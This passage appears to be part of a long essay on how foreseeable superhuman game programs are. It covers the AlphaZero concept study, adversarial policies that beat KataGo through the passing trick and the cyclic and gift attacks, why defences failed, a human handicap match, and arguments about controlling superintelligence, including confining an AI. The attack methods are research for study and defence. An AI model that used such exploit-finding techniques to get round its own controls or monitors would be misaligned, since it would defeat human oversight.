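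Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster found the plan useful but "not natural", apparently because of how it combined those ideas. Go players likewise knew the shoulder hit but were not used to seeing it on the fifth line.

Of the 13 concepts in the study, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. After seeing AlphaZero's solution to one puzzle, a player called it a nice idea that was "hard to spot". Each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one fewer correct answer could easily be bad luck, and the results do not show that any of the concepts is impossible for people to learn. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may sometimes have overthought the later puzzles.

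The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because if eight concepts improved and two got worse, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still more likely to be real than not, but it is less certain than the paper implies.

The study's design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few puzzles that the second set may have been easier. They describe no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they had made the same comparison for the student program. Looking at any dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions may teach a player to distrust the natural move, which would raise the later score without teaching a particular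 concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. They call the study a proof of concept.

The study also covers only ideas that another program could learn quickly from examples. This filter discarded nearly all the candidates before any grandmaster saw them. If AlphaZero has ideas that no person could learn, the filter may well have removed them. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much.

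### Explaining a move and foreseeing it

The objection is correct about the shoulder hit on the fifth line and the bishop's detour to g5. Experts came to understand both moves after seeing them, so neither is a case of strong cognitive uncontainability.

Understanding the moves afterwards does not mean anyone could have predicted them. Explaining a move that a stronger player has already picked out only requires finding reasons for it, while foreseeing it requires thinking of it among hundreds of legal moves and judging it correctly with no hint that it is special. A reader commenting on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* compares this to mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

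People also find it too easy to explain moves in hindsight. The same essay describes Go players who suspect an opponent of secretly using a program and check the game with a program of their own. Once they have seen its suggestions, they tend to decide that the suspicious moves were natural and that anyone might have played them. A professional's statement that move 37 now looks reasonable could partly reflect the same effect. The final puzzles in the chess study are better evidence of understanding because the grandmasters had to produce the moves themselves.

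Those puzzles also tested foresight directly, since the grandmasters were in effect predicting AlphaZero's moves. They were among the best players in the world, but they got only a quarter right before studying its solutions and still missed more than half afterwards, when they had just seen examples of the same ideas.

The evidence from Go is rougher but covers a longer period. Professionals now train with KataGo every day, and Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo plays the program's top-rated move just over 37% of the time. Because he is also looking for the best move, this rate roughly indicates how often the strongest human could predict the program's next move after years of practice. It probably understates his ability to predict its moves, because he may choose a different, equally good move or one that is awkward for a particular opponent.

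Most of his misses are therefore unlikely to be surprises like move 37 in 2016. He may well have considered KataGo's move and preferred another. Nobody seems to have measured how often KataGo's move is missing from a professional's list of candidates. That figure would show whether the weaker form of uncontainability still holds in Go.

A player can also get better at predicting a program without being able to explain it. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer chess forum, quotes part of an MIT Technology Review interview with a top Go player named Kim. Kim says that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and that learning from it depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing an intuition. The magazine adds that neither Kim nor Shin Jin-seo understands all of the AI's moves.

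This is the best evidence in Go for the strong form after ten years of study with the programs. It would be more convincing if someone had published a list of moves that professionals had studied at length and still could not explain. A player who says some moves remain mysterious may mean that no person could grasp them, or only that nobody has had time to work through them all.

### How people were able to learn

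During the match, Lee had only minutes to answer move 37 and could not ask AlphaGo what it was for. The professionals who later made sense of such moves had years to study them. They also had a complete record of every game, so they could return to a position as often as they liked and try a different reply each time without risking a loss.

Access to the programs mattered even more. Since 2017, players have been able to run superhuman Go programs on their own computers. Someone who doesn't see the point of a move can play the reply that seems to refute it, and the program will show what goes wrong with that reply. It will also estimate how much worse the more natural move would have been. Backgammon players had no program they could learn from in this way before TD-Gammon.

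The grandmasters in the chess study had less help than an ordinary Go player has at home. Their time was limited, and they could see the lines AlphaZero had calculated but could not try out replies of their own. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters might have learned more with more time and a chance to interact with the program.

People may not come to understand moves even when they have good conditions for studying them. Players can replay Stiller's long chess endings as often as they like and look up a perfect reply to every mistake in a tablebase, but they still cannot explain the purpose of many of the moves.

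## Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2026

Go players had been studying with KataGo for about three years when researchers trained a program that beat it in almost every game. The new program lost to amateurs, and it beat KataGo only by leading it into blunders that hardly any person would make. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) calls such a program an adversarial policy. It learns to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses, without learning to play well in general. The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

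### How to train an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, whereas in self-play the opponent changes whenever the program does. The attacker learned only from its own moves in those games. Its network started with random settings and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can, but the attack did not use the network's internal settings.

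They also changed the tree search. When KataGo looks ahead, it uses its own network to model the opponent's replies. The attacker's search used the attacker's network for its own moves but drew the replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trap has one obvious escape. An ordinary search would find the escape and value the trap at about −1, a certain loss. If KataGo's policy network gives the escape only a 5% probability, the attacker's search gives the trap a 95% chance of working and values it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = +0.9. A move that would lose to a good player can therefore be the best one against KataGo.

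This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Running KataGo's full search for every simulated reply is more accurate and helped in some positions, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first against an old, weak version from KataGo's published training history, and switched to a later version whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. In the longer of their two main training runs, they then let the strongest version search and raised its visits in steps to 131,072, waiting before each step until the attacker won 75% of its games.

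### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo was using mostly skip this step. The board is scored as it stands, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to neither player.

The first attacker took one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo instead passed, as if it had already won, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. The attacker scored points for its corner, but KataGo got none for large areas elsewhere because the attacker's stones were still in them.

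One weak opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the opponent took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo lost 247 of a sample of 250 games, though its network always estimated a more than 99.5% chance of winning after KataGo's last move.

The trick was less impressive than its win rate suggests. Under human rules, KataGo would usually have won these games. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and they had switched off its options for human-style play. However, KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional, and the trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits of search.

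The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost every game. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in some standoffs where passing is the right move because whoever plays first loses stones. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs, forcing KataGo to play and lose its stones.

### The cyclic attack

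Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo and found a much more serious flaw. Their cyclic attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones and then misjudge how safe the ring is.

The team's Go expert analysed one game in which the attacker played White and KataGo, with 1,600 visits, played Black. White opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began a small, square group in one quarter of the board that looked lost by any normal judgement. From move 74, White slowly closed in from outside. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones joined into a ring around the small group, and more white stones surrounded the ring.

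To capture the ring, White had to fill its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In attacks of this kind, capturing the small group in the middle is usually enough to save it. KataGo played elsewhere, and at move 189 White made the capture unavoidable. The ring was so large that losing it decided the game.

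In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, even later than AlphaGo's did after Lee Sedol's move 78.

The attacker won all 1,048 test games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% when the repaired KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than any person. Against the original KataGo, the attacker won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million, where even a powerful home computer needs more than an hour per move. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attacker used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

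More search helps KataGo. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions taken from games it had lost to a less trained attacker, each at its last chance to win. But the fully trained attacker set its traps further ahead. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games played at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

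The training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo. A version trained for about half as many GPU-days won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker, the program that defeats KataGo, as both Black and White. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, which breaks the usual pattern that a player who can beat a champion can also beat a beginner.

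David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information would come back to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, so a nearly captured ring would look very safe. To test whether the shape matters, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring without affecting who was winning or the best move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it does not prove that double counting is the reason.

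### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on KGS, a Go server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against the strong Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. In the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one member mentions a successful attempt by a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club amateur.

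The attacking program was much worse at switching opponents than Pelrine, who understood the plan and could adapt the details. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, presumably because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

People could explain the attack and use it after seeing a program use it, so it is not a case of strong cognitive uncontainability. It does support the weaker form, because nobody had come up with it beforehand.

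### Three defences

Several of the same researchers tested three ways to protect a Go program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They thought this should be easy in Go because an attacker has few legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and the defenders already knew which attack to stop.

Wu began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions containing rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new examples. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

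Wu, who writes as lightvector, had warned that an improved network was "probably still quite exploitable". The network had mostly learned to judge rings that were close to capture, so an opponent could still set a trap further in advance. KataGo learns to judge positions near the end of a fight first, and its judgement of earlier positions then improves gradually, as TD-Gammon's estimates did.

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on such positions for a year. One new attacker beat it with another ring. A second attacker used the "gift attack," which does not involve a ring. In this attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo's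 network receives a direct signal of which moves that rule forbids.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the new ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. But after only 293 more GPU-days of training, an older attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits by making the ring larger and more oblong.

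For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With a little search, each new KataGo could usually beat every earlier attacker. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits.

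The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. With less than 5% as much compute as the defended KataGo, it won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The rounds therefore protected KataGo against some attacks when it could search for longer. They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play somewhat, because the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

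The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods, so information has to cross the board in steps, while a transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. If the cyclic attack depended on this step-by-step process, a transformer might resist it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer through self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it "just shy of superhuman". At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

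The table gives the win rates of one ring attack against each program. The last column compares each attacker's total training, including training inherited from earlier attackers, with the training of the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
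| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training. The attacker that beat the transformer had trained for nearly five times as long as the transformer, so that result doesn't show that attacks take little compute. But most of that training had been against KataGo, and adapting to the transformer took only about 400 GPU-days.

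The transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. Rings are rare in normal games, and when a program plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to exploit the other's mistakes.

An amateur who knows to capture the group inside the ring can almost always defend against all these attacks. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had encountered but did not learn this general rule.

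### Later repairs and Ke Jie's claim

Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and tested it on 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack. The attack's probability of success was 24% against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. This is a partial fix at best, because KataGo's earlier defences also worked well against old attacks but failed against attackers trained to beat those defences.

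The KataGo project released its own transformer-based network in August 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis company, reports that the network is significantly stronger and misreads fewer complicated fights. That may mean fewer mistakes about rings, but the defeat of the earlier transformer is a good reason not to assume so. Nobody seems to have published a test in which any recent version of KataGo withstands a newly trained attacker.

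That same month, Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb". According to the Chinese media report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (Sanyan Caijing, 2026), he explained that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could beat the strong programs the same way. They play messy moves, and the program responds passively and gradually loses, even with a head start of nine stones. Ke said that this exploited a bug and did not show superior skill, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it then.

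Ke's description closely matches the cyclic attack, which Pelrine had already used to win with the same head start. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because the attack works on several programs with similar designs, but nobody has tried it on AlphaGo, so "certainly" is too strong.

"Playing dumb" is also a misleading name for the method, because senseless moves do not beat KataGo unless they are part of a plan that exploits a particular flaw. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that placed stones at random, along the edges, or in a spiral, and one that mirrored KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo searched with as few as four visits.

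### What blind spots mean for foresight

Just before White's move 189, a beginner who wanted to save the ring would have been right to disagree with KataGo. Yudkowsky had argued in 2016 that people who disagreed with one of AlphaGo's moves should conclude that they had misjudged the position. His later phrase, "superhuman with bugs", fits KataGo well, even though KataGo is much stronger than the AlphaGo he was writing about.

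*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) found that the same kind of training leaves mistakes even in games simple enough for an exact solver to check every move. In Connect Four, where players try to line up four discs, the program played strongly but chose one of the solver's best moves only 78.5% of the time, and it played none of 60 games perfectly. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may have been harmless, and the program had far less training than KataGo.

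A system can therefore lose to less capable opponents, but only if they know about the flaw. Until 2022, a prediction that KataGo would beat a human player on even terms would almost always have been right, and professionals who studied with it every day had not found a reliable way to win.

Good players had little chance of finding the cyclic attack by accident, because it involves giving KataGo most of the board and starting a group that looks dead, and they learn not to do either. Strong players had similarly learned not to consider a shoulder hit on the fifth line. KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning gave no warning, since they were highest in the games it was about to lose. A long record of wins is good evidence of how a program will play in the positions that opponents usually create, but weak evidence of how it will play in positions they avoid.

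Wu and others already knew that Go networks misjudge some patterns. One is the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early, and KataGo has a hand-coded routine to help with it. But Wang and colleagues did not know about the problem with rings until their attacker exploited it, and nobody knew that an opponent could create such rings almost at will. The failure was at least as hard to foresee as move 37, though it is much easier to explain in hindsight.

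A computer search found what years of human study had missed, so computing power can help people foresee this kind of behavior. Finding the passing trick took only 20 GPU-days, and the cyclic attack took about a hundred times as much. The researchers also needed a fixed copy of KataGo that they could play about a million times, a clear way to tell who had won, and a setting in which losing did no harm. The version mattered too, because an attacker that beat the latest KataGo did poorly against a very early one.

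Even then, failing to find a winning attack is weak evidence that none exists. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a searching KataGo. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. If the researchers had stopped after the eighth round, they might have concluded that the defence was working. The ninth attacker beat all of those earlier versions of KataGo, even when they searched for much longer.

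Once the researchers had an attack, they could train KataGo to resist that version with fairly little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become secure if it trained against enough different attacks, and they recommend looking for methods that use less compute to find them.

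## Handicap matches and what a constraint can guarantee

The cyclic attack beats KataGo by exploiting a flaw that its developer can try to repair. A handicap gives the weaker player a head start without reducing the program's skill. If the head start is large enough, the weaker player should be able to win without foreseeing the program's moves. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with two extra stones and won two games out of three.

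### Three games in Seoul

Shin played Black and had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move, and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap stones and the extra time as a way to give both sides roughly equal chances. Shin had reason to expect worse odds, because he had never won a training game against AI with two stones and had a chance only with three, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

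In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo approached a corner from unusually far away at move 3. Shin said afterwards that the move had undone all his preparation and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him, not just look for the best moves. Shin therefore played too cautiously, and later felt he had to take risks to make up for it. At move 90 he made a small mistake that KataGo exploited at once, leaving him no choice but to try to kill a white group in the centre. The attack failed, and he resigned after 245 moves (이 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

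羊城晚报 found no errors in Shin's opening, so the strange move may have hurt his confidence more than his position. He had hoped to reach the middle of the game about 13 points ahead and then protect that lead. He could follow that plan without predicting move 3, but he had to stay calm when his prediction failed.

For the second game, on 19 July, Shin chose an opening that would settle a large area early. It was the "flying knife", a long and difficult corner sequence with some variations of about 50 moves. Many players still make mistakes in it, but Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo. Morse suggests that KataGo followed the sequence because nothing in its training represents an opponent who has memorised one. Shin could probably predict many of the program's moves in that corner, since most alternatives would have lost points.

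The sequence also left less of the board to play on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Shin starts 18 points ahead and loses an average of 0.2 points per move over 100 moves. He loses 20 points in total, so he finishes 2 points behind. If he has memorised 25 of those moves and loses no points on them, he loses only 15 points and wins by 3.

After the opening, Shin avoided fights where he could and tried to protect his lead. KataGo started one anyway in the middle of the game, and Shin said he had thought for a while that he was losing. He found the right reply, played the ending accurately and won by 4.5 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) gives the length as 299 moves, while *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) gives 290.

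In the third game, on 21 July, KataGo opened differently, and both players built territory without a major fight. At move 80 Shin began an attack that helped him turn his strength at the top and in the centre into territory. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026).

That headline left out the handicap, although 천's headline two days earlier had mentioned it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) also left it out. Someone replying to CobraCommander in an online discussion wrote that they had assumed an even match from the headline until they read the article. 이's headline on the first game omitted the handicap too, which made KataGo's win look less impressive than it was. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat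 AI* quotes Shin himself as saying that it is "impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point".

### What two stones are worth

A two-stone handicap is like an ordinary game in which White passes on the first turn. Black also kept most of the advantage of moving first, because White received only half a point in compensation instead of the usual 7 or so. Morse puts Black's total advantage at about 18 or 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报 puts it at about 17.

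信報 reports that Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning. Such a figure normally comes from a Go program trained through self-play, so it would mean that KataGo, given two stones, would almost always beat another copy of itself. The figure is a poor forecast for a person, and Shin had already lost one game from the same head start.

Live in the Future estimates how much better KataGo played by subtracting Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap. The result is about 13.5 points for the second game and 7 for the third, and the site concludes that the gap between the two players depends heavily on the human's style. But a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make the win safer, as AlphaGo did, so the margin is an imperfect measure of skill. The first game has no margin because Shin resigned. The site also says three games are far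 too few to test the idea.

Morse notes that a loss of only 7 points over a whole game would suggest that Shin could keep the game close against KataGo if he moved first and White got no compensation. He rejects this conclusion as absurd.

We also can't infer much from the results about Shin's chances in a future match, because two wins in three games are statistically compatible with any chance per game from about 9% to 99%. His chance was almost certainly higher than the 10% that professionals have in casual two-stone games against FineArt, since he is stronger than other professionals and had hours to think, while they have a minute a move. With a 10% chance per game, he would win at least two games out of three less than 3% of the time.

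羊城晚报 had predicted after the first game that Shin would probably lose the match. The forecast was sensible but wrong. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can predict that the stronger player will win, but when a handicap makes the chances roughly equal, the observer cannot foresee the moves or the winner.

### How often Shin plays KataGo's move

Shin's moves matched the program's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Live in the Future traces both figures to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, Korea's professional Go league.

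The rate counts every disagreement equally, whether the move loses a tenth of a point or the whole game. A player could raise the rate by copying more openings and still play terribly in the first fight. The figures also predate the version of KataGo that Shin faced, and a different network or a longer search may select different moves.

The rate also doesn't show how well Shin could forecast a whole game. If he had a 37.5% chance of guessing each of KataGo's moves, independently of the others, he would guess ten in a row about once in 18,000 attempts. Real guesses are not independent, because some sequences are nearly forced and others allow many reasonable moves. He may have foreseen a long run of moves in the flying knife and very few in the fight that followed.

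Live in the Future claims that Shin won by abandoning the AI style that had made him famous. Shin partly supports this, saying that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) also reports that he went back to his own Go after the first game. But the site gives no agreement rate for the three games, and his most important opening in the match came from studying KataGo. He seems to have changed his overall plan while still relying on what he had learned from the program.

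Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games. He thinks KataGo's advantage is in judgement, because Shin might read out two lines, find that he was ahead in both, and have no reliable way to tell which was better. This is one teacher's opinion, and the more common view is that KataGo is overwhelming in complicated fights. Either way, settling territory early was a good plan because it left fewer positions to calculate or judge.

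### Missing pieces in chess

In chess, the stronger side usually gives a handicap by starting without one of its pieces. For years grandmasters could expect to beat superhuman programs that started without a knight. The grandmasters exchanged pieces whenever possible, because the extra knight mattered more as the board emptied. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 this way.

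Ordinary programs were bad at these games because they choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. Suppose a losing program must choose between a safe move that changes nothing and a trap that loses half a pawn if the opponent sees it but wins five pawns if the opponent doesn't. Against a person who misses the trap 30% of the time, setting it gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.15 pawns on average. A program that counts only the best reply values the trap at −0.5 pawns and plays the safe move.

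Developers have since trained special networks for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, to play at such odds. These networks keep the position complicated and set problems that people tend to get wrong. By 2026 players reported that the version that starts without a knight easily beat grandmasters. The versions that start without a rook or even a queen are strong enough to challenge masters. Much of this evidence comes from fast online games, and a grandmaster with several hours to think would probably do better.

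The extra knight is worth as much as it was in 2020, but grandmasters lost their safety margin because programs became better at exploiting human mistakes. Grandmasters could not have learned this from years of games against ordinary programs.

Shin noticed the old weakness in KataGo. He called the program "too perfect" because it would not gamble even when it was behind. KataGo has a handicap mode, which it learned from games between copies that searched different numbers of positions. This let the stronger copy try moves the weaker one would misjudge. Morse thought this mode was on because of the opening of the first game, but he also says that some of the handicap features were turned down for the match. The sponsors plan an annual match, and next time they may turn the mode on and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns. Shin told 이데일리 that he would like to try on less favourable terms.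 Two stones could easily be too few against the stronger settings.

### Results that hold against every opponent

A simple game shows how a player can be certain of the result without predicting the opponent's moves. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 12, and whoever takes the last match wins. The player who goes second can always remove enough to bring each round's total to four, so the pile falls to 8, then 4, then 0, and the second player takes the last match. This works whether the opponent is a child or a superintelligence, even if its choices are completely unpredictable, because it has only three possible moves each turn and the second player has an answer to all of them.

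The guarantee no longer holds if the second player has the rules wrong. Suppose the opponent may also take four matches, but the second player hasn't been told. Play goes from 12 to 8 to 4 as planned, and then the opponent takes all four and wins. The second player's reasoning was correct for the game they thought they were playing. The hide-and-seek agents that locked away the ramps had a similar problem.

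Draughts has about 500 billion billion possible positions, far too many for a trick like this, but computers have produced the same kind of guarantee. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues began work on the game in 1989 and proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that it is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They first built tables, similar to chess endgame tablebases, that gave the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines they needed reached positions with a known result.

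The researchers could prove that Black can avoid losing without examining every possible game. They needed only a plan that gives Black one good move in each position that could arise, whatever legal moves White makes. Suppose a game has ten moves, five by each player, and every position offers eight choices. There are about a billion ways to play it, but a complete plan for one player needs to cover only the opponent's choices, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 lines. To prove a draw, the researchers needed such a plan for each side.

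Schaeffer's program, Chinook, can therefore hold any opponent to a draw from the normal starting position. Even if a much more capable program played moves that no person understood, Chinook would have a reply that avoided a loss. Knowing the opponent's goals or methods would not strengthen this guarantee. The proof establishes only a draw, and it assumes that the opponent makes legal moves, that Chinook's computer keeps working and that the tables contain no errors.

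Nobody has a proof like this for full-sized Go. Erik van der Werf solved the game on a 5-by-5 board in 2002, but Lantz suggests that solving the full board may be beyond any physically possible computation.

A short argument proves that Black can at least draw the full game if White receives no compensation points. Suppose White, moving second, had a plan that always won. Black could pass on the first turn, making White the first to play, and then use the same plan. White could avoid losing only by passing too, which would end the game in a draw on an empty board. White therefore cannot have such a plan. But the argument does not specify Black's moves, so it would not have helped Shin at the board.

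A Go player who wants a safe handicap has to estimate it from results. Shin lost training games with a two-stone handicap and learned that two stones were usually too few. Even with no losses, a player would need 299 wins to be 95% confident that the chance of losing the next game was below 1%. Those wins would count only for the same program with the same settings, so the player would have to start again after an upgrade.

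## From the board to the open world, 2016 to 2026

The second player in the match game can guarantee a win because the opponent has only three possible moves. In the open world, people don't fully know the rules and can't list every possible action. Some writers therefore think more capable systems will surprise people more there than Go programs did on the board, since experts miss good moves even in Go, where they know every rule.

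Yudkowsky made this argument in 2016 with the example of an air conditioner. Even if 11th-century people had enough computing power to search a huge number of proposals for cooling a house, they would discard the diagram of an air conditioner as meaningless. They would also underestimate how much cooling was possible, because they would base their estimate on the best method they could recognise.

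By comparison, Go allows only small surprises of this kind, because people understand its rules completely. Yudkowsky expects more of them in any complicated, poorly understood domain, such as the brain of a person whose job is to keep an AI confined.

This argument depends on the assumption that a system will be as far ahead of people in the world as Go programs are on the board. When the rules are unknown, there is more room for good options that nobody has considered, but those options are also harder for a machine to find. An agent that understands a business poorly will also surprise the business's owner, mostly by making mistakes.

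### Yampolskiy's general case

Yampolskiy argues that unpredictability is a general limitation but is especially pronounced when a superintelligence works in an unfamiliar domain. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he repeats his proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. He uses game programs as present-day examples. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero knew that their programs would try to win, but not which move they would make each turn, and he thinks the developers of more general systems are in the same position.

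He also cites two results from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, such as ever producing a particular output. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them.

Neither result rules out proofs about a particular program. A program that follows the second player's rule in the match game will always win, and people can prove this without running it. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes without a shortcut become predictable when an observer ignores the small details.

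He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between observer and agent. The game evidence doesn't fit this well. The program that discovered the cyclic attack lost to a novice, yet the attack surprised lifelong Go players.

Yampolskiy is more persuasive when he points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most have bad side effects. How a Go program wins doesn't matter, because winning is all its owners wanted. Someone who asks an agent to raise a company's profits also cares whether it breaks the law to do so. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can still predict that a smarter agent will reach its goal, but that is reassuring only if the goal includes everything people care about.

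He still thinks people can make AI safer, because some predictions remain possible. His literature review includes several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests predicting the long-term future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

### What the board gives a machine

Sceptics reply that Go programs had training advantages that few other systems will have, so their lead over people may not carry over to other fields.

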